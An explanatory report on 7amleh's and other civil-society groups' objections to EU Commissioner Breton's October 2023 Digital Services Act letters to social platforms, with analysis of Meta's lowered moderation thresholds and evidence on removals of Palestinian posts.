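# Nadim Nashif and 7amleh on EU pressure on platforms under the Digital Services Act

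## 7amleh, the Digital Services Act and the letters of October 2023

In October 2023 Thierry Breton, then the European Union's commissioner for the internal market, wrote public letters to the heads of X, Meta, TikTok and Google about material circulating on their platforms after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. He reminded each company of its duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, and of the penalties for breaching it. In the *Civil society open letter to Commissioner Breton* (2023), published by the free-expression group Article 19, the Palestinian digital rights organisation 7amleh and other groups objected that Breton had misread the law. 7amleh also argues that such pressure leads platforms to remove lawful Palestinian speech.

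Nadim Nashif founded 7amleh in 2013 with Laura Samara and Manar Ya'aqub, according to the European Endowment for Democracy, and remains its executive director. The name is Arabic for "campaign". Nashif was a community organiser before he worked on digital rights. He founded and directed Baladna, an association for Arab youth, and set up the youth wing of the Balad political party, according to *Nadim Nashif*, his profile at the policy network Al-Shabaka. 7amleh researches online restrictions on Palestinians, trains activists in digital security and lobbies governments and companies. On its *About Us* page, it discloses, as Israeli law requires, that most of its money comes from foreign governmental bodies. It also runs 7or, an observatory that collects reports of removed posts, restricted accounts and online incitement, and it used those reports in *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression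 of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026). 7amleh therefore supplies some of the data used in the debate about moderation while also taking a side in it.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers companies that carry or store other people's material, from internet providers to social networks. It doesn't list forbidden speech but defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so whether a post is illegal always depends on another law. Virkkunen (2026), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, told the European Parliament on the Commission's behalf that this is usually a national law and only exceptionally an EU one. EU law does define some categories, including terrorist content and illegal hate speech, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services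 Act questions and answers*, and a post that is illegal in only one member state should as a rule be removed only there. The Act's preamble adds a point that matters in wartime, that an eyewitness video of a possible crime is not illegal merely because it shows an illegal act, unless recording or sharing the video is itself an offence.

The usual way to act against an illegal post is to send the platform a notice, which anyone may do. The platform must let people explain why they think a specific item is illegal, give its exact web address and confirm that they are acting in good faith. It must then decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", though the Act sets no deadline in hours. Notices have force because a company that hosts users' posts is not liable for an illegal one while it does not know about it, but must act expeditiously once it does know to keep that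 protection. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert bodies that national regulators have officially recognised.

National courts and authorities can also order a platform to act against particular items. The order must identify the item and the provision of law it breaks.

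No authority may impose on platforms a general duty to monitor what users post or to search for illegal activity. Platforms may search voluntarily, and doing so in good faith does not by itself remove their protection from liability. They may also remove lawful posts that break their terms of service, but they must apply those terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Users whose posts a platform removes have a right to a statement of reasons and to an internal complaint procedure.

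All of this concerns individual posts. For the biggest services, the Act adds a layer of duties about systems. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can become a "very large online platform" by decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The company must then assess at least once a year the systemic risks that arise from its service, meaning large-scale harms such as:

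- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to minors, public health or people's well-being, and gender-based violence.

A very large platform must address the risks it finds with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and must consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. It also has to consider how its service might amplify disinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive or for gain and that is liable to cause public harm. Disinformation is not in itself illegal, and platforms have no general duty to delete it. Lawyers call these duties about processes and design due diligence obligations, as distinct from orders to take down particular posts. Under them, a platform has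 to treat both the spread of terrorist material and the suppression of lawful speech as risks.

The Commission enforces these extra duties. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, sets out the sequence: requests for information, the opening of an investigation, a preliminary finding of breach, and a final decision that can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid the fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision. Banning a service essentially requires that it refuse to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved. Even a request for information is a formal step. The Act requires the Commission to state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants to know and set a reasonable period for the reply.

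The law took effect in stages. It entered into force on 16 November 2022, according to European Sources Online, and on 25 April 2023 the Commission designated the first 19 very large platforms and search engines. Their duties began on 25 August 2023, according to *EU opens proceedings against X for possible breaches of the DSA* (2023), by the law firm Slaughter and May. The other services covered by the law had until 17 February 2024 to comply, which was also the deadline for member states to appoint their own regulators, according to the Commission's questions and answers. When Breton wrote his first letter, the rules had applied to the very large platforms for less than seven weeks.

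### The four letters

Breton addressed the first letter, dated 10 October, to Elon Musk, the owner of X. He wrote that he had indications of people using X to spread illegal content and disinformation in the EU, then went through three obligations (Breton, 2023).

Breton's first point was that a platform must be clear about what its terms permit and enforce them consistently, particularly for violent and terrorist content. X had just changed its public interest policies overnight, which he said had "left many European users uncertain".

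Second, he told Musk that X must act on reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent and objective way and remove the content "when warranted". He said he had heard from "qualified sources" that potentially illegal material was circulating on X "despite flags from relevant authorities". He did not name the sources or the authorities, or identify any posts.

Breton's third point was that X needed proportionate and effective measures against the risks that disinformation posed to public security and civic discourse. His examples were old pictures from unrelated wars and supposed military footage that came from video games. He described this material as manifestly false or misleading, which is not the same as calling it illegal.

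Breton invited Musk to ensure urgently that X's systems were effective and to report to Breton's team on the crisis measures the company had taken. He expected X to be in contact with law enforcement and Europol, the EU's police agency, and to respond promptly to their requests. He said his team would shortly send a specific request on other DSA matters. He urged Musk to ensure a "prompt, accurate and complete response to this request" within 24 hours and told him that the answer would go into the Commission's file on X's compliance. He also reminded Musk that penalties could follow an investigation and a finding of breach.

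The 24-hour deadline was for replying to Breton's team, and he set no time limit for taking posts down. It is less clear what the reply had to cover, because the words "this request" come straight after the sentence about the specific request still to come. In *As Israel and Hamas go to war* (2023), Rose Jackson and Jacqueline Malaret of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab noted the same ambiguity across the letters, which left companies unable to tell whether they had to answer the points already raised or the formal questions to follow. Some press reports misstated the deadline. Hogg (2023), in *Zuckerberg's Meta given 24-hour deadline by EU to take action*, wrote in *Fortune* that Meta had a day to tackle the wave of disinformation, and a Reuters report in DT Next likewise described a deadline for taking measures. Breton had, however, asked for urgent action in the same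 letter and mentioned penalties two sentences after the deadline, so a company might well have wanted to show some removals in its answer.

Breton's letter of 11 October to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was milder, though it also gave the company 24 hours to respond. He referred to a surge of illegal content and disinformation on "certain platforms", without accusing Meta's in particular, and asked Zuckerberg to be "very vigilant" about the rules on terms of service, notices and mitigation. Much of the letter was about elections and had little to do with the war. Engadget's *EU official gives Mark Zuckerberg 24 hours to respond* quotes Breton's praise for steps Meta had taken before the recent elections in Slovakia, including faster responses and more fact-checking. Breton had also received reports of many deepfakes and manipulated items on Meta's platforms, some still online, and he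 wanted details without delay of what the company was doing about them. NPR's report, *'Walk the talk' or face fines* on Michigan Public, mentions the coming votes in Poland and the Netherlands.

The letter of 12 October to Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, was closer to the one Musk had received. *TikTok warned over disinformation following Hamas attack on Israel* (Fitzgerald, 2023) reports that Breton again claimed to have indications that people were using TikTok to spread illegal content and disinformation. This time he put children first, writing that TikTok had a particular obligation to protect its many young users from videos of hostage-taking and other graphic material. He repeated his points about notices and qualified sources, and again set a 24-hour deadline for a response. *After Meta and X, Thierry Breton asks Shou Zi Chew to stop* (Mangin) reports that he also said TikTok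 should properly differentiate reliable sources from "terrorist propaganda".

On 13 October Breton wrote to Sundar Pichai of Google and Neal Mohan of YouTube. He repeated the passage on minors and the demand, quoted in Fox Business' *EU official warns Google, YouTube about Hamas-Israel disinformation and graphic content*, to separate reliable sources from propaganda and from manipulated content such as repurposed videos. He also pointed to the elections due in several member states. Mangin's *After X, Meta and TikTok, Thierry Breton reminds Google and YouTube* notes that this letter had no 24-hour deadline. VOA's *Google Warned by EU About Disinformation in Israel-Hamas Conflict* quotes Breton urging the company to report "proactively" on the points he had raised. He closed with the same reminder about penalties.

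Breton posted images of all four signed letters on his own X account and on Bluesky, a rival network where he opened an account on 10 October. The Commission as an institution released nothing about them, and DFRLab could not establish whether the companies had received the letters by any other route. Breton gave his reasons in a reply to the civil society groups, *European Commission response to civil society* (2024), which he signed on 27 November 2023. He said he had written to the chief executives to highlight risks and incidents connected with the conflict and to request urgent and diligent action in line with their obligations.

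### The companies' answers and the formal requests

Musk replied publicly on X, asking Breton to list the alleged violations there so that everyone could see them. Breton told him it was "up to you to demonstrate that you walk the talk".

The company's fuller answer came from its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, in a letter dated 11 October that X posted the next day. Yaccarino wrote that X had removed or labelled thousands of pieces of content since the attack and had taken down hundreds of accounts linked to Hamas. According to Fitzgerald, she also reported more than 80 takedown requests from the EU and no notices from Europol, and she asked Breton for more details so that X could respond. Breton had referred only to "relevant authorities", which could have been national ones, so the lack of Europol notices does not refute him. Outsiders cannot tell from either letter which posts the authorities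 had flagged or what X did about them. Jackson and Malaret cite critics who found that Yaccarino had not addressed the main concerns about X, including its unclear moderation standards and the cuts to its trust and safety staff.

Of the four, only X published a reply to Breton. Meta told reporters that it had set up a special operations centre with fluent Hebrew and Arabic speakers, and YouTube told them that it had removed thousands of harmful videos. On 15 October, three days after Breton's letter, TikTok announced a command centre, more moderators who speak Arabic and Hebrew, and upgrades to the automated systems that detect graphic and violent content, according to TechNode's *TikTok takes further action amid disinformation on the Israel-Hamas war* (2023). The timing alone does not establish that the letter prompted any of these measures, since the violent war footage filling the platforms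 was reason enough for TikTok to act.

The Commission's formal procedure began on 12 October with a request for information to X, which according to AFP ran to 40 pages of specific questions. The European Commission (2023) said it had received indications of illegal content and disinformation on X, in particular terrorist and violent content and hate speech, and was examining how the company dealt with notices, complaints and risks. X had six days, until 18 October, to answer questions about its crisis response protocol, and until 31 October to answer the rest. The Commission could fine X for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If X failed to reply, the Commission could demand the information by a binding decision, with periodic penalty payments if X missed the new deadline.

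The Commission then sent requests for information to Meta and TikTok on 19 October. Both companies had to answer the questions on crisis response by 25 October and the rest by 8 November. The Commission asked Meta about its measures against illegal content and disinformation after the Hamas attacks, and about its protection of elections. It asked TikTok about terrorist and violent content, hate speech, disinformation and the protection of minors, according to *Commission sends request for information to TikTok under the Digital Services Act* (2023). By 26 October, when DFRLab published its analysis, the Commission had announced no such request to YouTube. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December, based partly on the company's replies, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* (2023).

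## What the letters asked and what the law requires

7amleh had already challenged Breton's reading of the Digital Services Act in July 2023, during unrest in France. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Breton said in an interview on 10 July that platforms would have to remove hateful content "immediately" or face "immediate sanctions" and a ban. 7amleh and 66 other organisations asked him to confirm that the Act allows no such punishment. In Article 19's *Civil society statement* (2023), they wrote that authorities may restrict access to a service only as a last resort, after repeated non-compliance and by order of an independent judicial body. Breton largely agreed in his answer, printed in Access Now's *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable* (2023), but DFRLab reported that many of the groups felt he had not addressed their concerns.

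Several of the same groups wrote to him again on 17 October, after the four letters. Article 19's website has two copies of this second letter, one listing 28 organisations as signatories and the other adding the European Partnership for Democracy as a 29th. Both lists include 7amleh. The accompanying press release, Access Now's *When tackling illegal online content related to conflict in Gaza*, gives the total as 30, made up of Access Now, Article 19 and 28 others.

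The signatories supported enforcement. They welcomed the Commission's efforts to make X comply, accepted that the Commission's enforcement team could ask platforms about illegal content and disinformation, and said they were alarmed by possible breaches at Meta and especially at X. They ended by repeating their support for "robust enforcement" that follows due process. Their four objections concerned Breton's interpretation of the law.

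### Illegal content and disinformation

The signatories wrote that Breton had drawn a "false equivalence" between illegal content and disinformation. They said the Act deals with disinformation mainly through due diligence obligations, but Breton had concentrated on swift removal. They warned that excessive restrictions in wartime could distort information that civilians need and affect the record of atrocities that courts might later use as evidence.

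The letter to X only partly supports this objection. Breton mentioned illegal content and disinformation together in his opening sentence, but he asked for removal only in the passage on notices of illegal content. He asked for mitigation measures against disinformation, in wording that DFRLab traced to Article 35 of the Act. He was entitled to ask for these because very large platforms must consider how their services amplify disinformation.

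Breton's omissions strengthen the objection. The Act's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lists several ways to reduce the risks from disinformation without deleting posts, such as withdrawing advertising revenue, making authoritative sources more visible and running awareness campaigns. Breton mentioned neither these nor freedom of expression to Musk. He gave examples of misleading posts but didn't mention how X's recommendation system might spread them. A company could easily have concluded that he wanted such posts taken down.

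In his reply of 27 November, Breton accepted that the Act's obligations distinguish between illegal and harmful content, and wrote that the law is "not about qualifying individual online expressions as illegal or harmful". Article 19 and Access Now welcomed this in January 2024, in Article 19's *Response to Commissioner Breton on civil society calls for a precise interpretation*. They added that a platform's measures must be necessary and proportionate as well as effective. By then the two sides agreed on what the Act says about disinformation, though Breton had not conceded that his letters were unclear.

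### The 24-hour deadline

The signatories wrote that the Act sets no deadline for removing content or responding to notices. That is true of the Act's binding provisions, but Breton's 24-hour deadline applied only to answering his team. The press release confused the matter by contrasting the Act's lack of a 24-hour period for responding to notices with "Commissioner Breton's demands", and the January statement repeated the contrast.

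The Act's preamble cites as a benchmark the EU's 2016 code of conduct on hate speech, a voluntary agreement that calls for platforms to process valid notices of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours. The preamble adds that other kinds of illegal content may need more or less time. The Commission brought a revised code into the Act's framework in January 2025, and the platforms covered must review at least two-thirds of hate speech notices within 24 hours, according to Agence Europe.

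The signatories had a stronger case when they said that nothing in the Act justified Breton's 24-hour deadline for replies. Article 67 lets the Commission set a deadline in a formal request for information, but Breton's letter to Musk did not take that form. It cited no article of the Act and listed no questions. DFRLab found no formal mechanism in the law for such letters.

An unnamed EU official disputed that criticism, saying the Commission was "100 percent in line with enforcement procedures", according to a press report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In the same report, Penfrat, of the network European Digital Rights, replied that platforms had no legal obligation to answer within 24 hours and accused Breton of making "empty threats on a social media site".

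Breton argued that the Commission may set time limits even where the Act prescribes none. He called this "normal administrative practice", noted that platforms may ask for extensions, and said the circumstances were extraordinary. His argument works for formal requests for information, but the October letters were not formal requests. Breton himself had distinguished the two in a speech to the European Parliament on 18 October, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2023), when he said that he had sent letters to four companies and that X had also received a formal request. That request gave X six days to answer even its most urgent questions.

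Article 19 and Access Now replied in January that demanding an answer within 24 hours while referring to sanctions was not normal administrative practice. They argued that combining the short deadline with the mention of sanctions could encourage platforms to moderate too heavily. Breton had tied penalties to a finding of breach, not to a late reply. But X's answer would go into its compliance file, so the company had good reason to take the deadline seriously.

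The signatories also warned that public letters could undermine the independence of the enforcement team in DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department. The law protects that team's independence less than the warning implies. Its preamble requires national regulators to be completely independent of government, but the Commission is the EU's executive and its staff work under politicians. Breton's reply did not address the point. Access Now, Article 19 and EFF raised it again in August 2024, when Breton wrote to X shortly before Musk's live conversation with Donald Trump. In Access Now's *Civil society statement*, they urged the Commission to let evidence guide its enforcement "rather than political sentiment".

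### Enforcing the platforms' own rules

Breton told Musk to "consistently and diligently enforce your own policies". The signatories answered that the Act contains no such obligation. Article 14 requires a provider to apply its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner".

A platform's rules usually forbid more than the law does. A company that bans praise of a listed organisation, for example, may remove a post that would be legal in every member state. Article 14 requires the company to consider whether removal is proportionate and how it affects the user's freedom of expression. Breton kept the word "diligently" but left out both limits. The signatories argued that when officials press platforms to enforce their own rules quickly, the platforms block legal content as a precaution.

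They went too far, though, in suggesting that the Act is not concerned with whether platforms enforce their rules. Under the preamble, very large platforms should "adapt and apply their terms and conditions, as necessary" to reduce systemic risks, and should assess whether their enforcement is appropriate. Breton's complaint about X's overnight policy change also has a basis in Article 14, which requires providers to have clear terms and to inform users of significant changes. He did not say whether X had told users about the change.

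Breton was more careful with Meta, asking Zuckerberg for strict compliance with "the DSA rules on terms of service", according to Reuters' *EU's Breton gives Meta's Zuckerberg 24 hours to detail disinformation response*. That wording covers the protections for users, so the objection applies mainly to the wording he used with X.

His November reply did not resolve the problem. He again wrote that platforms must "effectively comply with their policies" and with their due diligence obligations. He referred elsewhere in the reply to full respect for fundamental rights, but he did not mention proportionality in enforcing company rules. Of the four objections, this is the one where a small difference in wording matters most in practice, because a platform can satisfy a demand for consistent enforcement by removing every post that appears to break a rule, including lawful ones.

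### Contact with police and Europol

The signatories compared Breton's call for contact with the police and Europol to the duty in Article 18. Under that article, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If it cannot tell which state that is, it must inform the police in the state where it is established, Europol, or both.

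Under Article 18, a platform's duty begins when it suspects a particular crime. The article does not require general contact with the police during a crisis. The signatories complained that Breton had not specified any serious crimes in the EU that would justify his request, and his letter to X names none. Neither Breton's reply nor the January statement addressed this part of their objection.

The objection is weaker on two points. The signatories said that Article 18 sets no 24-hour limit, but Breton's sentence about the police did not include one. They also wrote of crimes "occurring in the EU", while Article 18 also covers crimes whose suspect or victim lives there. A threat in Israel or Gaza to a resident of France could therefore trigger the duty. Platforms may also cooperate with the police voluntarily, and authorities can issue binding orders under other provisions. Breton was entitled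 to encourage platforms to contact the police, but he should have distinguished encouragement from a legal requirement.

### The case for acting quickly

Breton and his supporters had reasons to act quickly. Bellingcat, an organisation that verifies online material, found a surge in false and misleading information about the Hamas attack and documented misleading videos on X, TikTok and other services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU warns TikTok over ‘illegal content and disinformation’* (2023). EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, described a considerable wave of it on all the major platforms, with examples from both sides of the conflict. It also reported that TikTok had announced removing more than 500,000 videos and 8,000 livestreams related to the conflict. TikTok removed them for breaking its own guidelines, so the figures indicate the scale of the problem but not how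 much of the material was illegal.

Breton told Parliament on 18 October that the Commission had asked platforms to prepare for Hamas broadcasting executions live. A livestream can reach a large audience before an ordinary complaint has been processed. He also cited the recent terrorist attacks in Arras, France, and in Brussels. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, told the same session that preliminary expert analyses indicated a "dramatic rise" in antisemitic content online, with X particularly bad at dealing with it. She named no experts and gave no figures. For terrorist material, there was at least X's own statement that it had taken down hundreds of accounts linked to Hamas.

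Many members of Parliament wanted the Commission to be firm. Renew Europe's *Online platforms must clean up their act* (2023) welcomed Breton's efforts, and one of the liberal group's members, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, said the companies' chief executives must act if they did not want "blood on their hands". Agence Europe's *Christel Schaldemose calls on Commission to stand firm with major digital platforms* reports similar calls during the debate. The signatories of the open letter also acknowledged the urgency and said that protecting civilians had to come first in armed conflict.

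Under the Act, the Commission can require very large platforms to take crisis measures when a war or terrorist attack seriously threatens public security in the EU, but only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023) that this board did not exist yet. The Commission could also order interim measures where it had initial evidence of a breach and users faced serious harm, a power Breton had described to the 67 groups in July. The missing board helps explain why he turned to letters, but he could still have described the platforms' duties accurately, and a shorter letter quoting the relevant articles would have been just as fast.

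### 7amleh's charge of one-sided framing

7amleh went further than the coalition. In *The Digital Services Act and Palestinian Digital Rights*, its EU advocacy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2023), argued that Breton and the EU had adopted a biased account of the war that neglected Palestinians and Israeli violations of their rights. She criticised Jourová for telling Parliament that platforms were becoming a tool for terrorists and a means of spreading antisemitic and violent content, without mentioning their use to incite violence against Palestinians. She also feared that officials' framing would lead platforms to label legitimate Palestinian accounts of events as disinformation.

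The published texts support her description of the framing. Breton's letter to Musk begins with the Hamas attack and does not mention Palestinians or Gaza. Neither commissioner mentioned them in the speeches of 18 October. Breton did warn that illegal content and disinformation could stigmatise "certain communities", but did not say which. Jourová spoke at length about antisemitism and said nothing specific about hatred of Palestinians or Muslims.

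Domínguez de Olazábal wrote that people had reported incitement against Palestinians from within the EU as illegal content and had received no satisfactory response. She did not say how many reports were made or give examples of the posts. In a longer paper the following April, *Palestinian Digital Rights and the Extraterritorial Impact* (2024), she cited an earlier case to explain the danger. In early 2023, she wrote, Israeli settlers had organised on X to incite violence against the Palestinian village of Huwara.

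EU law requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their religion or their national or ethnic origin. This protects Palestinians and Jews alike, so the law does not make the distinction she criticises. Her evidence is therefore about official priorities. A company that heard the Commission speak only of Hamas and antisemitism might have assigned its moderators to those subjects first. Showing that the Commission applied the Act with bias would also require knowing which posts and complaints it raised with platforms, but its formal requests are not public.

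Her April paper extended the criticism to the recommendation the Commission had published on the day of the parliamentary debate. The recommendation was non-binding and applied until 17 February 2024. It encouraged member states to name regulators early, since fewer than a tenth had formally appointed them, and to meet in an informal network to share information about online incidents. According to the European Commission's *Coordinating responses to incidents* (2023), the aim was to coordinate action on material such as terrorist content and unlawful hate speech before it seriously threatened public security.

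Domínguez de Olazábal objected first to the references to terrorism. The Commission had urged national authorities to issue removal orders swiftly and had drawn attention to the Terrorist Content Regulation, a separate EU law under which platforms must remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. She argued that platforms already misapply their anti-terrorism rules to Palestinian posts, and that cross-border orders often lead to worldwide removal. Access Now made much the same criticism. Jourová had described the regulation loosely to Parliament, saying that platforms must remove terrorist content within an hour if someone flags it. A flag is only a report, and the regulation's one-hour deadline applies to orders from a public authority.

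7amleh's paper also describes the hate speech code inaccurately. It says that platforms are expected to remove content within 24 hours in most cases, but the recommendation describes a commitment to assess the content and remove it "if necessary". The paper also suggests that the Commission's concern about intimidation of "groups of population" may have reflected a contested definition of antisemitism, which critics say includes examples that treat criticism of Israel as antisemitic. That suggestion is a guess, since the recommendation's recitals do not mention the definition. The recitals say that platforms should preserve removed content so that they can restore posts taken down wrongly, a safeguard that the paper leaves out.

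She was concerned about removal orders and, citing a Commission report, wrote that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office issued 249 of them under the Terrorist Content Regulation between 7 October and 31 December 2023. She did not say how many related to the war or whether any covered lawful posts.

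## Whether official pressure leads to automated removal of lawful speech

Domínguez de Olazábal also argued in her April 2024 paper that pressure from Brussels could lead platforms to take down lawful posts that no authority had ordered them to remove. She wrote that a platform threatened with an investigation may try to limit its liability by removing too much instead of examining each post in context. She expected that companies pressed to act quickly would rely more on automated tools, which handle context badly.

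She said that when a notice or official request arrives, a platform usually checks the post against its own terms before considering whether any law forbids it. Because those terms apply everywhere, the platform can remove a post worldwide even if it is illegal in only one member state, or in none. A cautious company might also delete a post globally after finding it illegal in a single country. She added that moderators trained for European disputes may not know the region or its languages, and that platforms may examine priority notices from trusted flaggers less thoroughly.

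She attributed the censorship of pro-Palestinian posts in the EU partly to enforcement of the Act and partly to the platforms' own global policies. She concluded that enforcement "may, and seemingly has, contributed" to violations of Palestinian digital rights.

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) explains that Meta should block a post only in the country whose law it breaks, but removes a post worldwide if it breaks the company's own rules. In 2021 Israel's Cyber Unit, an office of the state attorney that asks platforms to take down posts, made 5,990 requests, about 90% of them concerning Facebook and Instagram. Platforms complied with 82% of the requests, yet Meta reported restricting only 291 posts or accounts under Israeli law that year. The Cyber Unit cites company rules from the outset, however, so these figures show how far removals under those rules reach, but not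 how platforms treat notices from Europe.

### How a confidence threshold works

A classifier is a machine-learning system that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform sets a threshold and automatically removes posts that score above it. Suppose users publish 10,000 posts, of which 500 break the rules and 9,500 are lawful and permitted.

| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
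| Rule-breaking posts removed | 300 | 450 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 200 | 50 |
| Lawful posts removed | 100 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful share of all removals | 25% | about 73% |

The platform catches another 150 rule-breaking posts by lowering the threshold, but it also wrongly removes another 1,100 lawful ones. The classifier still leaves 87% of lawful posts up. It makes so many mistakes because lawful posts outnumber rule-breaking ones 19 to 1.

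A surge of violent posts lowers the share of removals that are wrongful. If 2,000 of the 10,000 posts broke the rules and the classifier's accuracy at the lower threshold was unchanged, it would remove 1,800 of them and about 1,010 lawful posts, so about 36% of removals would be wrongful. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend during a surge than afterwards. If a platform keeps it in place as violent posts subside, a growing share of its removals will be wrongful.

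### Meta's lower thresholds

Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its moderation decisions, that after 7 October it had lowered the thresholds for the classifier that detects violent and graphic content. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023, the Board noted that this made Meta less likely to miss posts that broke its rules but more likely to remove posts that did not.

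The case concerned an Instagram video posted in the second week of November, which showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta's automated systems removed it under the rule on graphic violence. Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. It restored the video behind a warning screen only after the Board took up the case. Meta conceded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited. It also conceded that the post should have stayed up even if it did, because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

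The case is a poor example of the effect of lower thresholds, because a post with such a high score may have exceeded the old threshold too. The Board also did not say that the change caused this removal. The case does show that a classifier can wrongly give war footage a high score, and that a user gains little from an appeal that depends on the same classifiers.

Meta's automated systems also removed posts sympathetic to Israelis. In a companion decision, the Oversight Board considered the removal of a video from 7 October of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. The caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack.

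The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it did not accept erring on the side of removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Meta had reduced the harm somewhat by not counting certain automatic removals against users' accounts, but by 11 December it had still not restored its earlier thresholds. The following spring, Meta said it had lifted "most" of its temporary measures. 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* answered that there was no clear evidence of this, and that it would be worrying if Meta had done so while the war and hate speech continued. The signatories wanted Meta to protect Palestinians from incitement as well as from wrongful removals.

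Meta filtered Instagram comments even more aggressively. Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that managers tightened the automatic filters after a surge of hateful comments, then tightened them again for the Palestinian territories alone. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the same investigation, Meta lowered the filtering threshold from 80% to 40% across several countries in the region and then to 25% for Palestinians. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about three in four comments scoring just above 25% would be harmless.

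Meta's spokesperson told the *Journal* that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. That is a coherent reason for treating the territories differently, but it holds only if the classifier can recognise violations. The *Journal* also reported that Meta's tools had struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic.

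### Removals of posts from the EU

The lower thresholds for graphic content covered posts from Israel and Gaza, and the comment filters covered the Middle East. As Meta described them, neither change explains why users in the EU had posts removed, so Domínguez de Olazábal needed separate evidence for those removals.

She had 127 cases that people reported to 7or, 7amleh's observatory, between 7 October 2023 and late January 2024. She acknowledged that only people who know about 7or report to it, so the cases may not reflect the overall pattern. She also said that users had been able to say they were in Europe only since the first week of October 2023. 7or therefore has almost no European figures from before the war, so nobody can tell from its data whether removals in Europe rose after Breton's letters. 7or recorded more than 1,350 cases on the major platforms between 7 October 2023 and 1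 July 2024, according to Agence Média Palestine's *La solidarité censurée* (2026). The European cases were probably a small part of the total, though the periods differ.

She also cites more than 100 cases in 16 EU member states, out of the 1,049 pro-Palestinian cases that Human Rights Watch collected in October and November 2023. She attributes this figure to the published report, but the main text gives no EU total and names only 15 EU countries in its list of where most of the content came from. The figure may have come from the report's two researchers, whom she had interviewed.

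Human Rights Watch published a call in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples of censorship of any viewpoint about Israel or Palestine. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 reports, looked at screenshots and context, and excluded cases with too little evidence or with speech that could count as incitement. Of the 1,050 cases they kept, one concerned a post supporting Israel. The organisation warned that this ratio does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. People who already distrust Meta or follow Human Rights Watch were probably more likely to respond.

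The cases are good evidence that Meta restricted peaceful posts by people in many countries, including EU members. They cannot show how often this happened, or whether Meta made more mistakes with pro-Palestinian posts than with others. Users rarely know why a platform acted, so their reports provide little evidence about official pressure.

### Whether the letter to Meta came first

On 13 October 2023 Meta announced that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in the three days after the Hamas attack. The total includes posts that Meta left up behind a warning. Those three days had ended by 11 October, the date of Breton's letter to Zuckerberg, but Bloomberg's *Meta Removes 795,000 Posts After EU Rebuke on Hamas Content* presented Meta's action as following his warning. UPI (2023) reported the period correctly and added that the daily figure was more than seven times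 the average of the previous two months.

Meta has not published an exact date for lowering its removal thresholds. Miranda Sissons, replying for Meta to United Nations experts, said that the company introduced its crisis measures "in the immediate aftermath" of the attack (Sissons (2024), in *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*). Meta said in the same reply that these measures included changes to the thresholds for automatic action, and admitted that such steps can limit "harmless or even helpful content". It told the Oversight Board that it made the changes because of a surge in violent and graphic posts. The *Journal* also reported that managers tightened the comment filters because of a surge, and Ynetnews puts the increase in comments at five to ten times the usual number.

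Meta had an interest in giving that explanation, since it would not want to tell its own review board that it had removed lawful posts to placate a regulator. But the surge is well documented, and no published account from inside the company attributes the lower thresholds to Breton.

Meta announced one change two days after Breton wrote to ask for details of what it was doing. Human Rights Watch notes that on 13 October the company said it was lowering the threshold at which it stops recommending borderline posts on Facebook and Instagram. This could have reduced the reach of users in the EU, although their posts stayed online. Breton's letter may have encouraged Meta to announce its measures, whatever its reasons for adopting them.

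The timing is weaker evidence against 7amleh's broader argument, which concerns the Act and the threat of fines as well as the letters. Meta's managers could have been thinking of the Commission on 8 October without hearing from Breton, and his letter could have made them slower to restore the old thresholds. Both are plausible, but no direct evidence supports either.

### Israeli requests, terrorism orders and Meta's own rules

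Other governments were asking for removals at the same time. By 14 November 2023, Israel's Cyber Unit had sent platforms 9,500 requests about the war, according to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch. Nearly 60% of them, or roughly 5,700, went to Meta. An Israeli official said platforms complied with 94% of the requests overall. Domínguez de Olazábal cites an October press report that put the compliance rate at 90% for Meta and 85% for TikTok.

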